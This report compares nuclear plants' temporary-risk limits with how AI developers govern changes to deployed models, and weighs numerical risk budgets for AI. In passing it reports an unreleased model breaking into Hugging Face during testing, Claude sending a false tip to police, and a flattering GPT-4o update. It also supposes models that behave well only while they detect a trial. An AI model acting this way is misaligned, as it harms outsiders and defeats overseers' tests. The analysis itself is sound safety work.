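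Publishing the weights has the same effect. Discussing the GPT-4o rollback, a commentator named Roetzer told the Marketing AI Institute that with an open-source model "you can't roll these things back." A developer can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. Leaked code and personal data are no easier to recover. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, lists a major leak of Anthropic's source code in addition to the model theft.

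Stolen weights correspond to a nuclear accident, and the period when a thief could get in is like the outage that made the accident more likely. That period is temporary. A developer could sensibly limit its length and take extra precautions while it lasts, as long as nobody treats closing the route as proof that no weights were stolen.

### Jumps in capability

New models are often more capable than the ones they replace, sometimes much more. Anthropic (2026) described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many tests. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous high was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. The five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress at that rate.

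If a developer measured the step against that trend, it would seem to disappear after four months, when the trend line reached 174. But nothing would have become safer. The model would be exactly as capable as on the day of its release, and only the baseline would have risen. Measured against a fixed baseline, the increase lasts for as long as anyone uses the model or a stronger one. (Index points measure performance on tests, so they do not show how much more dangerous a model is.)

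A jump in risk can be temporary when it comes from particular users having access to a model. The contractors had Mythos Preview for about two weeks and then lost access. A developer could do the same deliberately by giving a few testers temporary access. A general release is much harder to withdraw, because customers build products on the model and competitors may soon offer something similar.

The period when a developer does not yet understand a new model can end. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons before it had determined whether the model needed them, and called the step precautionary and provisional. Plant staff similarly treat a second generator as suspect until they know why the first one failed.

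Further tests may show that a model is more or less dangerous than its developer feared, but they change only the estimate of the risk. The risk itself falls only if the developer learns which safeguards the model needs and installs them. Suppose an old model causes two serious incidents a year. A new one would cause six with the old safeguards and three with better ones, which take two months to develop. Running the new model without the better safeguards for those two months adds an average of half an incident, compared with having them from the start. That increase is temporary, but the increase from two incidents a year to three is permanent. A time limit suits the temporary increase, if a developer can estimate the delay at all, but the permanent one needs a decision about whether to deploy the model.

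Even the period of poor understanding may not end. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest tests no longer register gains in capability, because its models already score so highly on them. An unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, scores about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the company's own index, with wide error bars. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage of Anthropic's August report that describes this jump as smaller than the last one. But Anthropic's staff already use the model, and it has not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

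Developers may also release new versions faster than they can study them. If a company releases one every two months and needs three months to understand each, it will always be running a model it does not yet understand. Apostolakis had a similar worry about the repeated use of calculated completion times.

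## Limits on changes to AI systems already in use

AI developers, web companies and makers of medical software all have rules for changing products already in use. Five questions from the nuclear rules help compare them: what triggers an assessment, whether there is a numerical limit, whether there is a time limit, whether anyone keeps a running total, and who enforces the rules.

### Google's error budgets

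The closest match to the nuclear 52-week tally comes from ordinary web services. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, set a target for the share of requests that a service should answer correctly. The error budget is the share that may fail. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a mobile game with a target of 99.9 percent. If the game's servers receive a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 may fail.

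The team can keep releasing new code, daily in this example, while failures stay within the budget. If failures over the previous four weeks exceed it, the team stops all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

Suppose 300 requests fail in a normal four weeks, and a faulty release makes 5 percent of requests fail for ten hours. At about 1,490 requests an hour, the release adds about 744 failures. The total of 1,044 exceeds the budget of 1,000, so the freeze begins. It would last almost four weeks, until the failures from the release drop out of the window, unless the team reduced normal failures to below 256. The incident used about three quarters of the budget, and the policy also requires a formal review of any incident that uses more than a fifth.

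Thurgood attributes roughly 70 percent of outages to changes, so a freeze removes the main cause. Google Cloud (2018) also ranks new releases among the top sources of outages at Google, but describes a freeze as a last resort. Nobody outside the company enforces the error budget. Under Thurgood's policy, disputes go to the chief technology officer. Google's *Implementing SLOs* says the method works only if everyone with a stake in the service has approved the target and the organization has committed to using the error budget in its decisions.

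Error budgets suit web services because failures are frequent and easy to count. If a change doubled the game's failure rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the count for a single day would rise from about 36 to 71, which is far more than chance would explain. Most failures also do little harm, since a player can usually try again.

Reactor accidents are too rare and too severe to manage by counting them. If the hypothetical plant's core damage frequency doubled from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, its operator would almost certainly see no accidents either way. If the plant had a yearly allowance of 10⁻⁵ accidents, the first accident would exceed it 100,000 times over. Nuclear operators therefore have to use estimated probabilities. Google's engineers accept that their method has limits. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, a published edition of their text, calls 100 percent the wrong reliability target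 for basically everything, but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

An error budget also doesn't count failures that the software records as successes. Requests to the flattering version of GPT-4o succeeded as usual, so a budget for failed requests would not have shown the problem.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The current guidance for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It is dated August 18, 2025, and followed a version from the previous December (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*).

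Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a law firm's summary of the December version, explains the benefit. The manufacturer includes the plan in its original application, and once the FDA has authorized it, can make the listed changes without applying again. The plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*:

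- A description of the planned modifications.
- The method for developing, validating and implementing them.
- An assessment of their impact.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the software on images from new types of scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If a new version finds only 93 percent, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to submit a new application, because the plan covers only strokes.

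This resembles the licence amendment that lets a nuclear operator calculate its own completion times, because in both cases the regulator approves a method once and the company applies it repeatedly. But the FDA's plans are for lasting improvements, so they have no deadline for returning to the old version. They also have no running total of added risk.

The approach works best for a device with one narrow job and a known right answer. A general chatbot has neither, so its developer would struggle to write a test that covered everything an update might affect. A plan also controls only intended changes, so it would not have prevented the software setting that switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers where nobody had intended it to.

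### When Anthropic reassesses its models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic does not publish a risk report for every new model, but two events require a separate analysis in between:

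- It publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, either from sabotage by the model or from automated research. It then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

Anthropic must publish within 30 days, but its staff can use the model in the meantime. The 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, so this deadline has the same weakness as a repair deadline that starts when somebody notices the fault.

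Earlier versions of the policy had a numerical trigger. From October 2024, the policy required a full assessment whenever effective compute (computing power combined with efficiency gains) had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Anthropic (2026) records that it once finished a round of evaluations three days late, and that it extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. A nuclear operator might make the same argument for a longer completion time but would need the NRC's approval, whereas Anthropic could change its own rule. It has published nine versions of the policy in under three years.

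Google DeepMind made a similar change. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. The September 2025 framework instead calls for another assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

Judgements of this kind can take account of changes that a compute figure doesn't reflect, such as a new tool. They are harder to verify, though, because an outsider with access to the company's records can check whether compute has grown fourfold but cannot easily prove that a model is "significantly more capable".

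Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to stop. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now commits to delaying its most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be right, but it makes the limit depend on what other companies do, whereas a nuclear plant's completion time doesn't depend on how safe other plants are.

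Like the nuclear rules, the policy distinguishes between temporary and lasting changes. If Anthropic departs from the safeguards described in a risk report, it must track and report the noteworthy changes, usually in a later report. The policy also calls on Anthropic to try hard to keep lasting changes from adding much risk. It sets no maximum length or size for temporary changes, so a gap as long as the eleven months on the contractor platforms could still count as temporary. The NRC also accepts larger increases if they are temporary, but it sets a deadline.

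Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate and whether a deployment goes ahead. They need the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures but does not judge the results.

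### When OpenAI reassesses its models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. OpenAI lists four examples:

- Every frontier model that it plans to release.
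- An agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it.
- A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights or adding major features.
- A small update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

The third example covers changes to the configuration as well as to the model, so adding a tool to an old model could require a new assessment. The fourth is harder to apply, because a developer can find an unexpected gain only by testing updates it expected to be minor. OpenAI uses automated tests with preset warning levels to find such gains, and its Safety Advisory Group can order deeper studies. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

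OpenAI publishes safety results for some updates as well as for new models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) covers an update to two existing models and reports how well they resist misuse and obey restrictions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published six weeks later, includes an assessment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

But the framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update nine days after this version of the framework, and flattery does not fall under any of the framework's three categories.

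By August 2026, OpenAI had found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and was preparing stronger safeguards for its release.

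OpenAI's new monitoring system resembles a nuclear precaution more closely than anything in the framework's text does. It checks every token, or small piece of text, that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-6 Sol. A detection target is useful because developers in most of the earlier AI cases took longer to notice a problem than to fix it.

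However, OpenAI was not running such monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A nuclear operator can likewise underestimate a plant's risk if its PRA leaves out a serious accident.

### The EU's rules on updated models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can adopt to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it intends to meet the Code. OpenAI also uses the framework to comply with a California law on advanced AI.

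For each model the Code covers, the developer writes a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, it reassesses the risks and updates the report as appropriate. OpenAI's examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or connections to other systems that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

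OpenAI decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, even if nothing seems to have changed. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception avoids duplicate work, but a developer could rely on it and then postpone the release.

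Between these checks, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. These tests can show that a full assessment is needed, much as a quick look at a plant's configuration can show that staff need to run the PRA.

The framework's definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The NRC's limits instead apply to how likely an event may become. OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of several kinds of harm, but the framework sets no maximum probability and no limit on how much an update may add. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act, so developers have more to lose by ignoring the Act's duties than by breaking a voluntary policy.

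### A proposed limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit for the whole industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words, it is:

Perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. (Models predict tokens, which are often parts of words.) If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

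A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that AI companies would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could therefore rise over time.

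Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing code or using tools without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to the limit would have good reason to use more reinforcement learning. A developer could also game the measure, for instance by making a model worse at predicting the agreed text but no less capable in other ways.

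Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that companies can calculate in the same way, if they agree on the text. But it describes only the model, so it stays the same whether the model's classifiers are on or off, and whether or not the model has web access. A perplexity limit might therefore slow lasting jumps in capability, as the NRC's limits on permanent changes slow increases in a plant's yearly risk, but it would not help when a safeguard is missing for a week.

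### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In other industries, engineers usually write one before a system enters service and seldom revise it. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues argued in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) that this approach would not work for AI, because the models and the ways people use them change too often.

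Cârlan and colleagues proposed a partly automated system, based on methods from self-driving cars. Developers link the claims in an AI system's safety argument to measurable indicators. If an indicator moves outside its permitted range, the automated system identifies the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether the argument still holds. They demonstrated the idea on a template argument about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

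Suppose a developer claims that novices cannot use its model to build a biological weapon, partly because classifiers check every conversation. A suitable indicator would be the share of conversations that the classifiers check on each platform. For Anthropic's contractor platforms, that share would have been zero from the first day. Measuring it would have required a source other than the classifiers' own records, because the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off those records.

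The method keeps an argument up to date but does not show that the argument was right to begin with, a question Cârlan and colleagues left aside. Nobody will choose an indicator for a danger they haven't thought of, which is the same completeness problem that PRA has.

Since then, developers have adopted safety arguments more readily than continuous updating. Anthropic's current policy calls for strong arguments about future models because the company found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. OpenAI's governance framework comes closer to continuous updating. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them. If it defined those conditions in measurable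 terms, its staff could watch them continuously, much as plant staff use a risk monitor.

### The practices compared

Of the practices compared here, only the nuclear rules limit how long a known increase in risk may last. Error budgets have the most complete running total, because they count every recorded failure, while the nuclear tally leaves out work that ends within the ordinary completion time.

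| Practice | What triggers an assessment | Numerical limit | Time limit | Running total | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear maintenance | Planned work or a changed configuration | ICDP of 10⁻⁶ for precautions, 10⁻⁵ as the upper limit | Completion time, at most 30 days if calculated | 52 weeks, for calculated extensions only | NRC |
| Error budget | Failures above the budget, or one large incident | For example, 1,000 failures per million requests | None | Four weeks | The company |
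| FDA change plan | Each planned modification | Test results set for each device | None | None | FDA |
| Anthropic's policy | Every 3 to 6 months, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | None for changes | 30 days to publish some analyses | None | Anthropic's leadership |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A deployment that could cross a new capability threshold | Warning levels in tests | None | None | OpenAI's leadership |
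| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Doubt about the latest report, and a check every six months | None for added risk | None | None | European Commission, through the AI Act |
| Perplexity proposal | A model reaching the agreed limit | Minimum perplexity | None | None | Undecided |

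## Whether a numerical budget could work for AI

Nobody appears to have proposed the full nuclear scheme for AI, in which a developer would calculate the risk added by each temporary change, stop at a numerical limit and keep a running total. Researchers have proposed parts of it, mostly since 2024.

### Proposals for numerical limits

Industrial safety standards give a machine a budget for random failures. In an early version of the idea, *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggested that an AI component could use part of this budget.

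*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for limits on risk itself. For example, a company might decide that an AI system must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how likely anyone is to misuse it.

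A risk threshold is expressed in terms of harm, so a company can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the company sets the limit before estimating the risk, it can't later decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, and recommended using them mainly to help set capability thresholds. They were considering large decisions, such as whether to release a model, not a two-week trial of a tool.

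*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of PRA in which assessors trace paths from features of an AI system to harm in society. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in a broad band, such as one spanning a factor of ten. Decision-makers compare the resulting report card with their own criteria.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, came closer to a usable number for cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

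Expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed in 10 percent of them and do $1 million of damage with each success, for a total of $100 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12 percent, the total is $180 million, so AI adds $80 million.

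Anterola and colleagues then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how people can access the model. The factor is 1 for a public service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model. This is similar to recalculating a plant's risk after its configuration changes. However, they chose their values for illustration, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to support any number.

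Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, proposed software that continuously monitors a deployed AI system. The software estimates how much of the risk comes from the system's data, hardware and models, and restricts their use to keep the risk within a budget. They proved that the system would stay within budget under certain assumptions. But the software infers the risk of harm from how the system behaves, without observing that risk directly, so the proof's usefulness depends on how accurate the inference is.

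### A shared budget for AI agents

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) makes the closest proposal to a nuclear running total. The paper simulates fifty AI agents buying supplies for one company. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 on an order, and the company limits its total exposure to losses to $250,000 a day. When a price alert prompts all the agents to buy at once, every order passes its own check, but the total exposure averages 2.4 times the daily limit. With a thousand agents, it reaches 48 times the limit. A nuclear plant has the same problem when many outages each stay within the limit for one outage but their combined risk is too high.

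The proposed remedy is a shared ledger, run by software outside the agents' control. Before an order goes through, the software counts 52 percent of its value toward a running total, and refuses the order if that would take the total above $250,000. Cancellations and refunds take a quarter of an order's value on average, and more than 52 percent only one time in 20. A $15,000 order adds $7,800 to the total, so the limit allows 32 of them. With the ledger, exposure stayed at about half the limit for every size of fleet.

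Mohammadi also simulated a rule that stopped all the agents once actual losses reached the limit. When losses took time to show up, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit. This is a good reason to count risk against the budget in advance if the harm is irreversible, whereas a web company can count failures against its error budget after they happen.

The ledger guarantees that the charges stay within the budget, but actual losses can still exceed it if the charges are too low or if one cause makes many orders go wrong together. The ledger covers agents' actions but not updates to the agents themselves. A developer could charge for an update in the same way, but would first have to work out how much to charge.

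### A two-week trial in numbers

The arithmetic for an AI trial would be simple. Suppose a developer estimates that its AI system causes severe incidents at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or one in 10,000 years. A new tool that lets the system operate customers' servers would raise the rate to 2 × 10⁻³. The risk added by a 14-day trial is:

(2 × 10⁻³ − 1 × 10⁻⁴) × 14/365 ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻⁵

If the developer's limits were 1 × 10⁻⁴ per trial and 1 × 10⁻³ per year, this trial and 12 more like it would be acceptable that year.

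Without the yearly limit, the developer might start a trial of a different tool every week. Fifty-two trials would together add a risk of about 3.8 × 10⁻³, or 38 times the baseline risk for a year, even though each stayed within its own limit. Because two trials would usually be running at once, this sum also assumes that the tools don't make each other more dangerous.

The table shows what happens if the true increase is 30 times the estimate.

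| | As estimated | Increase 30 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in severe incidents (per year) | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.7 × 10⁻² |
| Risk added by one 14-day trial | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 13,700 | 2.2 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 460 |
| Risk added by 52 trials | 3.8 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 260 | 0.11, or 1 in 9 |
| Time for one trial to reach 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 19 days | 15 hours |

An error of this size is plausible. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. That range spans a factor of ten, even though cybercrime happens every day. An estimate for a new tool and a kind of incident that has never happened could easily be further off.

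### Why a quiet trial proves little

The developer might hope to check the estimate by running the trial. Suppose the 14 days pass without a severe incident. By the earlier formula for random events, the 95 percent upper bound is the rate λ at which a quiet trial would have had only a 5 percent chance:

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ (14/365) ≈ 78 per year

The trial is therefore good evidence only against rates above 78 severe incidents a year, which is 39,000 times the developer's estimate. The trial had a 99.99 percent chance of passing without a severe incident if the estimate was right, and a 99.8 percent chance if the increase was 30 times as large. To lower the upper bound to 2 × 10⁻³ per year, the developer would need about 1,500 years without a severe incident.

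Counting conversations instead of days does not lower the bound. If the system handles a million conversations in the trial without an incident, the upper bound is about three incidents per million conversations. At that pace it would handle 26 million conversations a year, so the bound is again about 78 incidents a year.

Near misses can provide more information. Suppose the developer counts every unauthorized action on a customer's server, and believes that one in 1,000 would cause a severe incident. If the trial has no unauthorized actions, the upper bound on severe incidents falls to 0.078 per year. That is much lower, but it is still 39 times the estimate, and it depends on the one-in-1,000 figure, which the trial didn't test.

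### EPRI's conditions

Weglian lists features that make configuration risk management useful to a company:

- It has redundant systems, especially ones that lose redundancy during maintenance or testing.
- It relies on redundancy or diversity to limit accidents.
- Analysts can calculate the risk with fault trees.
- Staff can assess the risk qualitatively, using decision trees for each safety function.

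AI deployments have some redundancy. Training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a classifier can block those the model would have answered. Developers lose some of this redundancy when they switch classifiers off for testing. But these layers may not fail independently. Suppose a model complies with 2 percent of dangerous requests and a classifier misses 1 percent. Both would fail on 0.02 percent of dangerous requests if their failures were independent, but on as many as 1 percent if the model complied with every request the classifier missed.

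| How the two layers fail | Harmful answers with the classifier on | With it off | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.02 percent | 2 percent | 100 times as many |
| Half the requests that get past the model also get past the classifier | 1 percent | 2 percent | Twice as many |

In the second case, switching the classifier off seems less serious only because the classifier gave little protection. People who want dangerous answers search for wording that gets past both layers, so the second case may be closer to the truth. A developer can measure how many known attacks get past both layers, but can't measure this for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

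The condition about fault trees is harder to meet. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that AI systems do not consist of components that analysts can evaluate separately. This is true of the model, but the software around it has ordinary parts, such as filters, logs and access controls. A developer can record how often each one stops working.

The qualitative condition fits AI best. Before a change, staff could check which safeguards would remain to refuse dangerous requests, block answers, detect misuse and cut off access, much as plant staff check remaining safeguards when they assign colours during shutdown. This would reveal a missing safeguard but would not produce a number for a budget.

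### Six premises

A numerical budget for changes to AI systems depends on six premises:

1. Analysts can estimate the harm and its baseline rate.
2. They can calculate the increase before the change.
3. Risk grows with time and stops when the developer reverses the change.
4. There is a safe state to return to.
5. The change adds no new way to fail.
6. The system does not respond to the limit.

### Whether analysts can estimate the harm

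The worst harms from AI have not happened, so analysts cannot check their risk models against real outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who found this problem largely unsolved. The baseline is also becoming harder to measure because, as attackers adopt AI, fewer attacks will show what people could have done without it.

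Core damage is rare, but nuclear analysts can count failures of pumps and generators. An AI developer could count classifier outages and blocked requests, and measure how long it took to notice faults. It has no similar record of how often people with dangerous intentions get useful help and then succeed, and that gap may account for most of the uncertainty.

The evidence that a numerical budget could work for AI is best for harms that are frequent and minor. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives each use of AI a failure budget, which allows at most 0.1 percent undetected failures for the most sensitive uses and triggers a warning as failures approach the limit. A bank could use such a budget for loan decisions because it would see enough mistakes to measure the failure rate.

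Analysts must also decide which harm to count. Safety engineers often multiply probability by severity, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that severity would appear infinite if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A budget can avoid this problem by limiting the probability of a defined event, as the nuclear limits do for core damage. Someone still has to choose the limit, and there is little agreement across other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹.

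Developers could also abuse the choice of baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers measure added risk from inconsistent baselines. If the developer in the example assumed that a competitor would soon offer the same tool, it could say that its trial added almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company might then behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

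### Whether analysts can calculate the increase beforehand

Nuclear analysts can rerun the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) before an outage, but an AI developer usually has records of how the old version of a system behaved and has to work out how the new version would behave.

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined what such records can show about changes to the rules that decide which of an agent's actions to allow. The records can show much of what would change if a new rule simply stops the agent, but if the rule lets the agent try something else, they can't show what it would try. In two cases of this second kind, the records alone didn't settle the question. Restarting the agent from saved points just before each blocked action did, with half as many agent calls as a live test.

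This is encouraging for common failures. But the tests aimed to predict, to within 1.5 percentage points, how often the agent would break a rule, while for the trial in the example, analysts would need to estimate a rate of a few incidents per thousand years. To estimate a rate that low, they would have to model the steps between a broken rule and a severe incident.

Those steps may share causes. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection, yet most current risk models treat such abilities as independent. Correcting this takes a lot of work because each pair of parameters has to be checked, and a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs while one with ten has 45. Most risk models also cover only a few chosen scenarios, so their totals are closer to a lower bound on risk than to the upper bound a safety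 limit needs.

The coarse bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use reflect this uncertainty better, but they are too wide for a running total. If analysts could only place each trial's added risk between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, 52 trials would add between 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.2 × 10⁻³. The developer could not tell whether it had used about half its yearly allowance of 10⁻³ or about five times that amount. The bands would still help it reject a trial that might add 10⁻².

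### Whether risk grows with time and stops on reversal

The ICDP formula assumes that two days in a configuration add twice as much risk as one. This may be wrong for an AI trial. If attackers need three days to find a flaw in a new tool, a two-day trial adds almost no risk from that flaw, but a 14-day trial adds most of the risk the flaw could pose. Cutting the 14-day trial to seven days would hardly reduce that risk.

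Harm can also come long after the developer ends the trial, because somebody who got help during the trial would still have it afterward. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm over 12 months, but acknowledge that developing a biological weapon may take several years.

A developer could account for late harm by counting all the harm the trial might eventually cause against its risk budget, instead of only incidents during the 14 days. Mohammadi does this for purchases by counting the loss that remains after any refund. The method is sound in principle, but estimating the harm from knowledge that somebody may misuse in three years is much harder than estimating the loss from a cancelled order. A numerical budget works best when a safeguard is missing for a known time and any harm would follow quickly.

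### Whether there is a safe state to return to

Operators can return a reactor to its baseline by reinstalling the generator. An AI developer may have no such baseline, as Anthropic's contractor platforms show. Attackers may also have since learned to exploit a flaw in the older version of a model, and customers may have come to depend on the new one.

As with shutting down a reactor, the fallback doesn't have to be free of risk, only safer than continuing.

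In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) proposes software that puts a price on each risky action an AI agent wants to take and allows the action only if enough remains in a reserve. Each kind of action has a fallback. The software logs a request to delete a database without carrying it out, turns a large payment into a draft for a person to approve, and sends a commitment to an outside party to a human operator. Under such a rule, Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably have gone to a person first.

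Chen's tests covered database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. The reserve needed before the software released half of the agents' authority differed by a factor of 22 between settings, so a developer could not safely copy a budget from one use to another. The method also suits actions better than answers, because software can easily detect a payment but needs an imperfect classifier to detect dangerous advice.

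### Whether the change adds a new way to fail

Removing a generator makes known accidents more likely, and the NRC relied on this when it argued that errors in risk estimates partly cancel. Switching off an AI classifier is similar, because the developer installed it to guard against a known danger.

Giving an agent a new tool can add failures that the existing risk model doesn't include. Before an agent had web access, it could not send a form to the police, so a model of the old system would not have included that failure. If analysts changed only the numbers in that model, they would calculate no increase in risk from the new failure. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can find ways to fail that its designers never put in their diagrams, and compare it to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

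One proposal is to look for new dangers systematically, by going through a system's abilities, its knowledge, what it can access and the areas of life it could affect. An analyst who did this for web access might well have listed false reports to public bodies. Such a search makes omissions less likely, but nobody can show that it found everything. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the list of dangers is complete when a safeguard is missing, but not when the system gets a new tool or a more capable model.

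### Whether the system responds to the limit

Unlike a pump, an AI system might behave differently because its operator has a deadline. Zhao and colleagues found that their predictions failed when the agent was told about the new rule in its instructions. In tests by Chen, models also differed in how many further risky actions they proposed after the software refused one. A model that can tell a trial from ordinary use might behave well for 14 days and differently afterwards.

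Attackers can also adapt, for example by waiting until a trial ends and a wider release begins. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes turning vague limits into numbers with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link causes by probability. But Jackson and colleagues note that the standard kind of network cannot directly represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

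The developer can keep the accounting where the AI system can't change it. In one of Mohammadi's simulations, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones. Limits on single payments let the full amount through, but a shared ledger allowed only $459,000, however finely the attacker divided it. This protects the running total, but the estimate of how much harm each action does could still be wrong. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the developer also needs tests that it can't easily recognize.

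### Proven upper bounds

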